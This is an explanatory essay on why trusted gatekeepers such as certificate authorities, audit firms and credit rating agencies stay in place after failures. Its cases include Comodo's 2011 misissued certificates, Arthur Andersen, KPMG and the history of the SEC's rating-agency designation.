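# Entrenched Trusted Gatekeepers and Whether They Can Be Removed

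## What it means to designate a trusted gatekeeper and to remove one

A trusted gatekeeper is an organisation whose approval, record or permission other people need because somebody has designated it as trusted. Examples include credit rating agencies, credit bureaus, identity systems and the companies that certify websites. The designation is supposed to rest on good conduct, but it can remain after the good conduct ends. For example, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike (2011) complained in *SSL And The Future Of Authenticity* that the web was locked into trusting certificate companies such as Comodo, and that neither users nor browser makers had any workable way to stop.

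A website certificate is a file that ties a web address to an encryption key, so that a browser can check that it has reached the real site. A company called a certificate authority digitally signs the certificate. The browser's maker keeps a list of authorities, known as the root store, and the browser accepts the signature of any authority on that list.

On 15 March 2011 an attacker broke into the account of a Comodo partner that checked applicants on Comodo's behalf, and used it to obtain nine certificates in the names of Google, Yahoo, Skype and others. Comodo (2011) stated in its incident report that it revoked all nine as soon as it found them, and that the attacker never reached Comodo's own systems or signing keys. Even so, anyone who held these certificates and controlled a victim's network could have impersonated the sites, and most users would not have noticed.

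Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered withdrawing trust from Comodo but decided against it. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), advising users to distrust Comodo's certificates risked breaking a significant portion of the legitimate web. Mozilla instead added the serial numbers of the bad certificates to a block list, which it shipped on 22 March, six days after Comodo's warning.

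Mozilla's *CA/Comodo Misissuance Response* gave a preliminary estimate that distrusting only the one Comodo root (master certificate) involved would have broken 205,000 sites, or 13% of the secure web. The digital rights group EFF had scan data from August 2010 showing that the root had directly signed 85,440 certificates and that another 120,000 domains depended on it through 50 other authorities. Most of the second group could probably have kept working, because other roots also certified them or could be brought in to do so. That leaves about 85,000 sites certain to need new certificates, a little over 5% of the secure web on Mozilla's numbers. EFF still called the root "too big to fail". Marlinspike gave a much higher figure, telling Espiner (2012), in *Marlinspike*, that distrusting Comodo would break "a quarter to a fifth" of the internet. He was talking about the whole company, not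 one root, and he gave no source.

Mozilla considered removing Comodo. On 24 March, in a public discussion begun by Schultze (2011) in *Web Browsers and Comodo Announce A Successful Certificate Authority Attack*, Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson named switching off all of Comodo's roots as one possible result. She was "extremely concerned" about the company's record. After an earlier failure, Comodo had announced that its own checks now covered the "vast majority" of its partners. That turned out to mean 91%, according to *Responses from Comodo* by Mozilla's Gervase Markham (2011). On 11 April, the day Marlinspike published his essay, Wilson wrote in the same discussion that Mozilla was not planning to disable Comodo's roots.

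Wilson also gave reasons other than breakage for not removing Comodo. She gave it credit for catching the fraud itself and telling the browser makers when it could have kept quiet, and she thought prevention more useful than punishment. Schultze replied that this approach would teach authorities to neglect their checks and confess afterwards.

That September, Marlinspike asked in the slides for his talk, *SSL And The Future Of Authenticity* (AppSec USA, 2011), what had happened to Comodo, and answered "nothing". That is a little unfair, since Comodo had taken away all its partners' power to check applicants, but it did remain a trusted authority. Marlinspike told Kayle (2012), in *SSL certificates are flawed*, that the company lost no business and that nobody sued it or removed it as a trusted authority. The certificate business later renamed itself Sectigo and described itself as the world's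 largest commercial certificate authority (Sectigo, 2018). In September 2026, it was still the authority for 5.0% of the websites whose authority W3Techs (2026) could identify.

### Whom must I trust, and for how long?

By 2011 many people agreed that the certificate system was in trouble, but they disagreed about why. One camp thought there were too many authorities. EFF had counted about 650 organisations that could sign certificates, and any of them could sign for any site. Marlinspike pointed out that there had once been effectively only one, VeriSign, which could charge and do what it liked. Critics now attacked the browser makers for admitting other authorities, after attacking them in VeriSign's day for excluding them.

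He was also unimpressed by the idea of limiting each authority to its own territory, so that a Chinese government authority could certify only Chinese sites. Many people who visit Chinese sites don't want to trust the Chinese government either. He didn't think removing a few disreputable firms would be enough, because he saw no firm in the industry that was free of wrongdoing.

Whether there is one signer or 650, nobody can take back the decision to trust them. Marlinspike therefore wrote that the first thing to ask of any proposed replacement is "who do I have to trust, and for how long?" If a system fixes its list of trusted parties permanently, the length of the list matters very little.

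He called the missing property trust agility and gave it two elements. A person can easily revise a decision to trust at any time, and individual users can choose whom to trust. The argument for the first is that a gatekeeper that cannot lose its position has little reason to keep deserving it. The argument for the second is that a website's owner picks the certificate authority, but the visitor's data is at stake, and visitors differ about whom they find trustworthy.

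The second element is the weaker of the two. Marlinspike built a system called Convergence, in which the browser asks a set of "notaries" to confirm that a site is genuine, and the user can add or drop notaries. Google's Adam Langley replied in ImperialViolet's *Why not Convergence?* (2011) that 99.99% of Chrome users would never change the default settings, a figure he said was not an exaggeration. He argued that the default notaries would then carry enormous traffic and Chrome would stop working whenever they failed, so Google would end up running them. Marlinspike conceded to Espiner that most users would leave the choice to their browser, but said he found this "entirely reasonable".

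If so, the user's choice is in practice the browser maker's choice. Langley's objection weakens the first element less. Websites buy nothing from notaries, so a browser maker could drop a bad one without breaking any site, which Mozilla could not do with Comodo. But the objection also raises a new worry that a browser maker that runs the notaries itself might be responsible for its own removal.

### Four roles

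Arrangements of this kind have four parties, and arguments about them often go wrong because people confuse two of the parties. A mortgage application involves all four. The lender knows nothing about the applicant, so it orders a report from a credit bureau and uses it to set the price of the loan or refuse it.

| Role | What the party does | In a mortgage application | On the web |
|---|---|---|---|
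| Designator | Grants the designation and could in principle withdraw it | A regulator or mortgage buyer whose rules call for a bureau's report | The browser maker that keeps the root store |
| Trusted gatekeeper | Supplies the approval, record or permission that others need | The credit bureau | The certificate authority |
| Relying party | Acts on what the gatekeeper supplies | The lender | The person using the browser |
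| Subject | Is the person or firm that the gatekeeper judges, records or admits | The borrower | The website's owner |

Custom can designate a gatekeeper without any formal act. If every lender in a market orders credit reports even though no rule requires them, there may be no single office with the power to undo the designation. *F-PKI* (Chuat and Krähenbühl, 2021) defines "relying party", a term from certificate engineering, as any entity that uses the public key in a certificate, and the term fits these lenders equally well.

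Lenders pay the credit bureau, while websites pay the authority that certifies them. In both cases, some people harmed by bad work have no contract to cancel, such as a borrower with an error on file or a visitor who types a password into a fake Yahoo site.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

Whether a gatekeeper is trusted depends on what everyone else does, while its trustworthiness depends on its own behavior. On the web, trusted status is an entry in a list. Comodo therefore had the same status on 16 March 2011 as on 14 March, regardless of what anyone had learned about its partners in between.

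A gatekeeper is entrenched when removing it would be so disruptive that it keeps its position despite conduct that would have barred it at the start. Erwann Abalea, a participant in the discussion that Schultze began, described how this happened with browsers. An authority needs a browser to accept it in order to sell certificates, but once it is accepted, the browser needs the authority because users want their websites to load. Abalea called this "insane." Eddy Nigg of StartCom, a rival authority and therefore not a neutral source, complained that newcomers had to undergo extensive scrutiny and fresh audits while established firms with repeated failures faced no comparable review.

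A gatekeeper can also be dominant because it is good. If a bureau has most of the market because its records are the most accurate, lenders could leave but don't want to. As long as the gatekeeper behaves well, outsiders can't distinguish this from entrenchment by market share alone, so the evidence has to come from what happened to gatekeepers after they failed badly. Even that evidence can be unclear. Comodo, for example, is a likely but unproven case of entrenchment. Its failures were serious, and the disruption that removal would cause clearly weighed on Mozilla, but Wilson also had unrelated reasons for keeping the company.

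Regulatory capture is different from entrenchment. A captured designator has come to serve the firms it oversees and does not want to remove them, whereas a designator facing an entrenched gatekeeper may badly want to remove it but be unable to accept the disruption. Critics suspected Mozilla of being captured. Schultze saw in its certificate team a "posture" against anything that might inconvenience the certificate authorities. Mozilla's own explanation pointed to entrenchment. The two problems can occur together, but they need different remedies, because replacing captured officials still leaves 85,000 websites needing new certificates.

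Designation as a trusted gatekeeper is a privilege, and losing it is the penalty. The term "gatekeeper" has nearly the opposite meaning in the European Union's Digital Markets Act. Under that law, the European Commission designates very large online platforms as gatekeepers in order to restrain them with a list of duties and prohibitions. The designation does not require anyone to rely on those platforms.

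### Forms and measures of removal

Removal means ending a gatekeeper's position in practice. There are four ways to do it:

- Revocation: the designator withdraws the designation while it is still in force.
- Non-renewal: the designator lets the designation run out, or stops it from covering anything new.
- Replacement: another gatekeeper takes over the work.
- Bypass: relying parties find a way to manage without the gatekeeper's approval, whether or not the designation still stands on paper.

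Revocation, non-renewal, replacement and bypass were all under consideration in 2011. Mozilla listed two forms of revocation, covering either one of Comodo's roots or all of them. It also listed a form of non-renewal, in which Firefox would keep accepting Comodo's existing certificates but reject any issued after a certain date. This would have spared existing sites, but it required changes to Firefox's code. Replacement meant getting Comodo's customers to move to other authorities, and Marlinspike doubted that a browser maker could coordinate so many. Convergence was an attempt to bypass certificate authorities.

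A decade later, in 2021, Chuat and Krähenbühl wrote that browsers could still only distrust an authority completely, which also harmed legitimate sites. They proposed letting a browser rank some authorities above others for particular sites. The browser would still accept certificates from lower-ranked authorities unless these conflicted with what a higher-ranked one had certified. This would let a designator demote an authority without removing it, an option between a reprimand and complete distrust.

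The legal right to remove a gatekeeper does not guarantee the practical ability to do so. Mozilla controlled its own root store, so it had every right to remove Comodo and could have deleted it from the list in an afternoon. But as Nigg observed even while calling for action, Mozilla could not do this alone without making Firefox a worse product than browsers that kept Comodo.

The right to remove a gatekeeper can also be missing. Some engineers wanted to move the job of certifying sites into DNSSEC, a system for authenticating the internet's address records. Marlinspike objected that VeriSign ran the records for every address ending in .com, and neither users nor browser makers could change that. Deleting VeriSign from a root store, by contrast, was possible, though unrealistic.

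Three measures make removals comparable across fields as different as bond ratings and web security. The first is how long removal takes, counted from the day the misconduct becomes known to the day relying parties no longer depend on the gatekeeper, even if the withdrawal was announced earlier. The second is what removal costs, including switching costs, which are what relying parties and subjects must spend or risk to move to another gatekeeper. The third is who bears these costs. The measures involve trade-offs. Mozilla's cut-off date would have cost less than immediate revocation but taken longer, because old certificates would have stayed valid until they expired.

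Mozilla took six days to block nine certificates issued by Comodo, and it never removed Comodo as a trusted issuer. Removal would have mostly harmed parties who had done nothing wrong: site owners would have needed new certificates, visitors would have been locked out in the meantime, and Mozilla would have lost users to other browsers. Paul van Brouwershaven, commenting under Mozilla's post, wanted to shift that burden. He argued that browser makers should force a recall of Comodo's certificates, with refunds for its customers, just as carmakers recall cars with safety faults.

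## Why a designation can outlast the trust behind it

Comodo stayed in Firefox partly because removing it would have meant replacing 85,000 certificates, each a chore for a site owner. Switching costs like these are the simplest cause of entrenchment, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys what economists know about them. When a buyer needs something repeatedly and switching sellers is hard, the first purchase largely determines the later ones. Sellers compete hard for that first purchase, often by charging very little, and make the money back from customers who can no longer leave easily.

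Farrell and Klemperer write mostly about prices, but a trusted gatekeeper can also benefit from its position by doing less work, such as checking fewer documents or leaving errors uncorrected. It will keep every customer whose losses from this are smaller than the cost of switching.

Auditing gives some idea of how much these costs matter. US law requires companies that sell securities to the public to have an independent accountant examine their accounts. The auditor is the gatekeeper, investors are the relying parties, and the company is the subject and pays the auditor. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed companies for *Audits of Public Companies* (2008). Of the large companies surveyed that had not recently changed auditors, 44% said the time, effort and cost of a change mattered greatly in their decision to stay.

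### Nobody gains by leaving alone

If switching costs were the only obstacle, each customer would leave as soon as bad work did it more harm than switching would. With network effects, the decision also depends on what others do. A product has network effects if each user gains when more people use it, as speakers of a language do. The gain can also come through the other side of a market, as when a browser with more users leads more websites to support it.

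The result is a coordination problem. Suppose 100 lenders each get a benefit of 5 a year from an established credit bureau. They would each get 8 from a better-run rival if they all used it and sent it their records. A lender that moves alone gets 1, because the rival has almost no records yet. All 100 lenders would be better off with the rival, but each stays because moving alone would reduce its benefit from 5 to 1, even if the move itself were free.

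Farrell and Klemperer describe two versions of the problem, which Farrell and Garth Saloner had compared to animal behaviour in 1987. Horses tied to one another don't wander far, because none can move independently and standing still is the obvious choice for all of them. Penguins want to dive for fish, but the first one in is the most exposed to predators. The horses need a signal that they all believe, while the penguins need someone to compensate the first one in or push them all in together. Mozilla was in the penguins' position in 2011, since the first browser to drop Comodo would have lost users to the others.

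Talking helps less than one might expect. The survey cites a model by Jeremy Bulow and Klemperer in which agreement can take a very long time if no one gains by giving way until others do too, as in standards bodies that need near-unanimity. Having several good alternatives can also be worse than having one, because the people who leave may split up among them, making each too small to be useful.

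A big customer offers a better way out, because its move makes moving more worthwhile for everyone else. Farrell and Klemperer therefore expect fewer of these traps in markets where at least one layer is highly concentrated. A handful of browser makers, for example, could coordinate a move that millions of website visitors could not. A designator can also coordinate a move by withdrawing the designation, which gives everyone a signal to leave at the same time.

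Staying with an incumbent is not always a mistake, though. Farrell and Klemperer point out that people lose something real when they break with what everyone else uses, and that in simple cases newcomers are too willing to strand the people who remain. Economists still disagree about whether even the QWERTY keyboard is an example of a bad standard surviving. Customers don't stay forever, but their survey quotes a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, who ran Intel, that an incompatible improvement has to be "ten times better" to win. Being somewhat more honest than an entrenched gatekeeper may therefore not be enough for a rival to replace it.

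A newcomer also lacks the incumbent's records, which are files on millions of borrowers for a credit bureau and mostly a record of earlier audits for an auditor. Among large companies that told GAO they would not consider a smaller audit firm, 65% said that reputation or name recognition mattered greatly, and 54% cited the expectations of shareholders, banks and other financiers. An audit firm builds a reputation for auditing large companies by doing that work, so a newcomer needs a large company to hire it before it has the reputation.

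Some of this advantage is deserved. In the same survey, 92% of these companies doubted that a smaller firm could handle their size and complexity. Their doubt was reasonable, since the four midsize firms combined had over 2,600 fewer professional staff than KPMG, the smallest of the four largest. The advantage can also shrink. Midsize and smaller firms raised their share of audits of companies going public from 18% to 40% in the years after 2003, although most of those clients were small.

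### What law and lobbying add

Legal rules can keep customers coming to a gatekeeper even if its work is of no use to them. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, asked why credit rating agencies had prospered since the mid-1970s even though, in his view, their grades of how likely borrowers were to repay told investors less and less. He argued that the agencies had begun to sell a form of permission, which he called a "regulatory license". Regulators had written ratings into their rules, so a good rating saved a borrower or an investor money whether or not it was accurate.

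He explained the idea with an imaginary company, Upton Sinclair, Inc., that grades meat. With no regulation, shoppers pay for Upton's grades only as long as the grades are reliable. If Upton passes bad meat, its grades lose their value and it loses its business. Then the Department of Agriculture announces that people may buy only Grade A meat, and later that only approved raters may award the grade. Two things change:

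- The approved raters can charge more, because everyone needs them and few others may compete.
- Upton can give Grade A to meat padded with fat and filler, as long as the department leaves its approval in place.

Upton still has a reputation to protect, but its reputation with the department matters most. Partnoy proposed deleting ratings from the rules and, for bonds, replacing them with credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand from a risky borrower. This would remove the gatekeeper's legal privilege without closing it down.

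Stigler (1971) explained such rules in *The theory of economic regulation* by arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He argued that they most want control over who may enter, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, whose power to insure new banks had cut entry into commercial banking by 60%.

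Voters don't stop this, since each of them has little reason to. Stigler noted that US oil import quotas cost the public $5 billion or more a year and would have lost a direct and informed vote. But people don't vote on each issue separately. They elect representatives who decide thousands of them, and a citizen who spent a week studying oil quotas would save very little, while an oil company would gain a great deal. A gatekeeper defending a rule that requires its approval has the same advantage, since its whole business may depend on the rule and each relying party pays only a little for it.

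Stigler's theory is too strong as a general law. He himself acknowledged that politics gives small firms and powerful outsiders some influence, and according to ProMarket (2021), the view that industry simply captures its regulator later gave way to the view that several interests bargain with one another. Partnoy's own evidence includes an awkward case, in which Thomas McGuire, a senior executive at the rating agency Moody's, told regulators in 1995 that their use of ratings was a "chronic sickness" in his business. Partnoy found this odd coming from a firm that the rules protected, and guessed that Moody's expected to do even better under open competition.

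Other legal protections have good purposes but still favour incumbents. Each US state licenses accountants separately, which burdens small firms whose clients operate in several states. Accountants must own the majority of an audit firm, which protects its independence but limits where it can raise money. A firm may not audit a company for which it also does certain kinds of consulting. According to GAO, 96% of large companies bought some non-audit services from one of the four largest firms, so a company that wanted a new auditor might already have made one of them ineligible.

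Some have also proposed protecting the large audit firms from collapse by capping what they can owe in lawsuits, or by prosecuting guilty partners but not the firm. A former regulator told GAO that giving up criminal action against firms would offer them a "safe harbor to commit fraud".

However, the law doesn't fully explain why gatekeepers keep their position. Small and large public companies must both be audited, but the four largest audit firms' share of companies with revenue below $100 million fell from 44% in 2002 to 22% in 2006, while their share of companies with revenue above $1 billion stayed at 98%. The small companies had other auditors they could use, though part of the decline came from the big firms dropping small clients or pricing them out.

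### When does removal pay?

A simple rule shows how these causes combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of how any regulator decides. The designator removes the gatekeeper if

(h − r) × T > n × s + D

The left side is the harm that removal would avoid, where h is the harm the incumbent does each year, r is the harm its replacement would do each year, and T is the number of years considered. The right side is the burden that removal would impose, where n is the number of relying parties, s is the burden of switching for each, and D is the general disruption.

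In this example, h = 10 million, r = 4 million, T = 5, s = 10,000 and D = 5 million, with sums of money in dollars. Removal avoids $6 million a year for five years, or $30 million in total.

| | 1,000 relying parties | 10,000 relying parties |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | 30 million | 30 million |
| Cost of switching | 10 million | 100 million |
| General disruption | 5 million | 5 million |
| Total cost of removal | 15 million | 105 million |
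| Does removal pay? | Yes | No |
| Yearly harm above which it pays | 7 million | 25 million |

The bottom row comes from solving the rule for h, which gives r + (n × s + D) / T. For 1,000 relying parties that is 4 + 15/5 = 7 million, and for 10,000 it is 4 + 105/5 = 25 million. At the original harm of 10 million, the break-even point is 2,500 relying parties.

Each cause of entrenchment works through one of these quantities. A newcomer without records does more harm at first, which raises r. A gatekeeper that many systems depend on has a high D. A designator worried about the next election or the next quarter has a low T, which also favours the incumbent. With 10,000 relying parties, removal would be worthwhile only if the designator counted at least 17.5 years of benefits. Phased removal, which browser makers later used against some certificate authorities, works mainly by lowering s.

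A gatekeeper that knows the rule knows that with 10,000 relying parties it can do up to 25 million of harm a year and keep its position. Careful checking costs money, and below that ceiling the threat of removal gives the gatekeeper no reason to spend any. It does have a reason to raise the ceiling, for instance by making records hard to transfer or by keeping rivals weak. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that, for much the same reason, firms probably choose incompatibility too often.

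The example assumes, however, that harm stays at 10 million while the number of relying parties grows tenfold. If the harm done by both the incumbent and its replacement also grew tenfold, removal would cost 105 million and avoid 300 million in harm. Size therefore protects a gatekeeper only if dependence on it grows faster than the harm it does. That is plausible for misconduct that hurts a few people at a time, as with Comodo's nine fraudulent certificates, but much less plausible for a credit bureau that makes errors in one of every hundred files.

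The rule also ignores how each decision affects other gatekeepers. A designator that follows it consistently shows them how much misconduct it will tolerate. It might do better in the long run by removing an offender even when the switch isn't worthwhile in that case, to make the threat of removal believable, but it will always be tempted to make an exception when the time comes. Fines and closer supervision can partly make up for the weak threat, since they punish offenders without making anybody switch.

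The calculation so far assumes that the designator counts all the harm, but it often bears little of it. Fraud victims are scattered and may never learn who was at fault, while people whose websites stop loading know whom to complain to. Suppose the designator gives the harm one-tenth of its true weight but gets the full blame for disruption. The 30 million then counts as 3 million, which is less than D alone, so the designator keeps the gatekeeper even with 1,000 relying parties. This can happen without anyone bribing or capturing the designator.

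A designator can also make the opposite mistake. If it counted the harm but ignored other people's switching costs, it would compare 30 million with 5 million and remove a gatekeeper with 10,000 relying parties, at a net loss of 75 million overall.

### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

Removing one gatekeeper can also leave fewer alternatives when the next removal is considered. In the 1980s, eight large accounting firms audited most big American companies. Mergers reduced them to five by 2000. In 2002 the Justice Department indicted one of these, Arthur Andersen, for obstruction of justice over its work as auditor of the failed energy company Enron. Clients, partners and staff left in large numbers, with many clients leaving before the trial ended. The firm dissolved that year, leaving four.

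Andersen's collapse shows that designated gatekeepers can fall. It was one of the biggest audit firms and its clients had high switching costs, yet it was gone within months. The coordination problem worked against it. Once some clients left, the others had a reason to hurry, because a company gains nothing by being the last client of an auditor that may soon lose the right to practise. They also had four similar firms to go to. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, made switching easier by giving Andersen's clients more time to file audited accounts.

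But nobody could undo Andersen's removal. When the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, there was no firm left to benefit. No new firm grew to take its place, either. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) found that Andersen's end and the earlier mergers had significantly increased concentration, and that smaller firms faced significant barriers to entry.

Five years later, GAO's 2008 study found that 86% of large companies were unlikely to choose even a midsize firm if they needed a new auditor. GAO also simulated the loss of the smallest of the four remaining firms, assuming its clients would move to other firms in the same proportions as Andersen's had. The audit market's score on the standard index of market concentration would have risen from 2,300 to about 3,000. The government then counted any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Some companies would have had only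 one or two possible auditors left. In the rule's terms, Andersen's removal had raised both s and D for whichever firm came next.

Having only four firms did less damage than this may suggest. Large companies in industries whose audit markets were 10% more concentrated than average paid about half a percent more in fees. GAO saw no compelling need for action and made no recommendations, but it worried about losing another firm.

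In 2005, KPMG admitted to criminal wrongdoing. According to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), the firm had helped wealthy clients claim at least $11 billion in phony tax losses, which cost the government at least $2.5 billion in taxes, and had hidden the schemes from the tax authorities. The Justice Department charged the firm but did not seek a conviction. It agreed to defer prosecution until the end of 2006 on condition that KPMG pay $456 million, close two parts of its tax practice, cooperate and accept an outside monitor. Prosecutors separately charged nine individuals, including six former partners.

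KPMG complied. In January 2007, a judge granted prosecutors' request to drop the charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

Many people thought prosecutors spared KPMG because they feared having only three large audit firms. Weil (2005), in *KPMG to Pay $456 Million In Settlement on Tax Shelters*, wrote that an indictment would almost certainly have destroyed the firm. Two lawyers, Michel and Thorn, said the prospect of only three worldwide firms was "undoubtedly" a prime rationale for the agreement, but this is an inference, and they cite no official who said it.

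The official record supports a weaker claim. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that the agreement protected "innocent workers and others" from the consequences of a conviction. Rediff (2005) reported that, at the news conference, Gonzales and other officials avoided linking the settlement to earlier cases. The Department of Justice's *Fact Sheet* (2005) justified such agreements by the admissions, reforms and cooperation they secure, and did not mention the audit market. When GAO later asked department officials whether they had considered the consequences of a firm's failure in the KPMG case, they declined to comment.

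Fear of general damage from a conviction is on record as a reason for deferring KPMG's prosecution. Fear of a three-firm audit market is another likely reason, though no official has confirmed it. Some circumstantial evidence supports it. Justice Department guidance told prosecutors to consider the effect of a prosecution on the public and on blameless employees. The department also knew about the shortage of audit firms, because its antitrust division had objected in the late 1990s to a merger between KPMG and Ernst & Young that would reduce "the already limited number of firms" able to audit the biggest companies. But differences from Andersen's case could also help explain the deferral. KPMG's offence concerned tax advice, as the SEC (2005) stressed, and the firm had cooperated extensively.

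### Does reputation keep gatekeepers honest?

Many economists would object that the removal rule leaves out the strongest restraint on a gatekeeper, its interest in being believed. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made the general argument in 1981. A firm that customers trust can charge more than its costs, and it loses this extra income if customers catch it cheating. It will stay honest as long as the future income is worth more than the gain from cheating. Carl Shapiro added in 1983 that the extra income has to be larger if customers are slow to discover bad quality. On this view, high profits help make a gatekeeper reliable.

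Audit firms provide some evidence for this. Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest American accounting firm, went bankrupt in 1990, and academics told GAO that lawsuits had ruined its reputation and its ability to win new work. Some of Arthur Andersen's clients left before its trial reached a verdict.

The argument depends on customers leaving. Suppose a gatekeeper earns 2 million a year from being trusted, which is worth 20 million today at an interest rate of 10%, and could make 5 million once by cheating. If cheating is certain to end the income, honesty is the better choice. If cheating ends the income only with probability q, honesty pays only if q × 20 million is more than 5 million, so q must be above one in four. Entrenchment lowers q. Partnoy made the same point in a footnote, writing that a firm will harm its reputation if the expected profits exceed the expected losses.

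However, designation can also raise a gatekeeper's income by limiting competition, which gives the gatekeeper more to lose. If the income in the example doubled to 4 million a year, a one-in-eight chance of losing it would be enough. A valuable designation may therefore make a gatekeeper more careful than open competition would, but only if the designator can actually withdraw it.

In a 2009 model, *Rating the Raters*, Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet found that concern for reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. Once everybody trusts the agency, it has little more trust to gain by turning down a bad product, and it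 would lose the fee. This result doesn't depend on the agency having a regulatory licence, so a gatekeeper that relying parties could easily drop may still cheat if one lucrative kind of approval provides most of its income.

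## Credit rating agencies and the withdrawal of legal status

In 2010 the US Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, roughly as Partnoy had proposed eleven years earlier. At the end of 2023 the three largest rating agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, still accounted for 94% of the outstanding ratings from officially recognised firms. If their position had depended on the regulatory licence, they should have lost market share after the change.

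A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower, or issuer, may be a company, a government or a legal shell that owns a pool of mortgages. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to repay, given as a letter grade. S&P's grades run from AAA down to D, for default, in steps called notches. BBB− and above counts as investment grade, and anything lower is "junk". Until about 1970 investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' manuals. Since then the issuer has usually paid, so the gatekeeper is hired by the party it assesses, as in auditing.

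### The 1975 designation

Regulators used ratings before they had an official list of raters. In 1936 they barred banks from holding bonds below investment grade. The list came in 1975, when the SEC revised its net capital rule, which requires brokers to keep enough liquid assets to pay what they owe. When brokers count a bond toward this requirement, they must subtract a safety margin from its market price. The SEC set this margin at 2% to 9% for bonds with good ratings, depending on how long they had left to run, and at 15% for most others.

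A broker could have abused this by finding a friendly firm to give out AAA ratings. The SEC therefore accepted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". Its staff decided that three agencies qualified because people used their ratings nationwide, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) names them as S&P, Moody's and Fitch.

Nobody seems to have intended to license the credit rating industry. As the SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) explains, the agency adopted the term in the title solely for its net capital rule and in thirty years never defined it. Congress used the term in a 1984 law on mortgage securities, and by 2005 it also appeared in state laws, foreign rules and private contracts.

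A new agency that wanted the status needed a letter from the SEC's staff. According to the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007), the staff's main test was whether the predominant users of ratings across the country already considered the agency credible and reliable. But those users were largely brokers, insurers and funds. They needed ratings that counted under the rules, so they had little reason to buy from an agency that did not yet have the status.

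The SEC (1997) proposed writing the test down as a list of attributes. The Justice Department's antitrust division objected that requiring national recognition would shut out nearly all newcomers, and the SEC never adopted the proposal. The staff recognised four newcomers between 1982 and 1991, but by the end of 2000 mergers had made all four part of Fitch. The SEC (2005) counted nine firms that had ever held the status, five of which still held it.

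### What the status is worth

The Canadian agency DBRS provides the best evidence. The SEC's staff recognised it on 24 February 2003, according to guidance that FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has since withdrawn. DBRS was already rating many companies that borrowed in the United States. Recognition did not immediately make those ratings better informed, but they now counted under the rules.

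In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan compared the yields on these companies' bonds before and after that date. Where DBRS rated a company one notch higher than the other agencies did, the company's borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt.

Kisgen and Strahan found that the effect of recognition on yields came from DBRS's favorable ratings, and that it was larger near the investment-grade line, where the rules make the most difference. If recognition had simply made investors pay more attention to DBRS, its unfavorable ratings should have raised yields just as its favorable ones lowered them. Dion Bongaerts, Martijn Cremers and William Goetzmann (2012) found something similar for Fitch in *Tiebreaker*. Fitch's rating mattered mainly when Moody's and S&P had put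 a bond on opposite sides of the line, so that Fitch's rating decided whether the bond counted as investment grade.

Agencies with official status do not seem to be better raters than those without it. William Beaver, Catherine Shakespeare and Mark Soliman (2006) compared Moody's with Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors that then had no official status, and found that Egan-Jones changed its ratings sooner. Moody's may have had a good reason to move more slowly, because many contracts and rules depend on official ratings and the people who use those ratings therefore want them to be stable.

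It is harder to establish whether the status makes a rater worse. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (Patrick Behr, Kisgen and Jérôme Taillard, 2018) compared Moody's ratings of companies from before and after June 1975. Companies given a particular grade after the change defaulted or got into serious trouble more often than companies given the same grade before it. Moody's had become more generous, as Partnoy's theory predicts.

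This comparison looks at ratings before and after a single date, but other things changed for the agencies in the 1970s. S&P began charging corporate issuers in 1974, and John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that its ratings then rose to match those of Moody's, which had been charging issuers since 1970. So how agencies are paid can raise ratings without any action by the SEC.

The agencies became stricter with ordinary companies while they had their legal privileges. Ramin Baghai, Henri Servaes and Ane Tamayo (2014) found that average ratings fell by three notches between 1985 and 2009, holding companies' characteristics constant. The agencies were lax about mortgage securities, a newer and very profitable line of business. This difference fits the model by Mathis and colleagues better than it fits a simple explanation based on regulation.

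### Opening the list and emptying the rules

The large agencies rated Enron investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which replaced the staff letters with a registration procedure. The SEC must now register any applicant that meets the requirements. Seven firms registered in September 2007. The insurance specialist Demotech became the tenth in July 2022, as Carrier Management (2022) reported. The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* listed eleven firms in January 2026.

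The act reduced the old circularity but did not end it. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026), which concerns an application by Egan-Jones, sets out the requirement that large investors certify they have used the applicant's ratings for at least three years. An entrant must therefore find institutions willing to use its ratings before regulators recognize them.

Congress also barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so the SEC has to keep a list of trusted firms without taking a view on whether their work is good. SEC staff (2025) therefore say that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves.

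The mortgage crisis began a year after the act. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown", which Egan-Jones (2026) quotes in criticizing its larger rivals.

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave every federal agency a year to find where its rules relied on credit ratings, and told it to replace them with another standard of creditworthiness. In April 2011 the SEC's commissioners voted unanimously to propose the change for several rules, including the net capital rule, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC Moves to Remove Credit Ratings* (2011). The SEC (2014) published the final version in January 2014, so the net capital rule no longer mentioned the legal status it had created.

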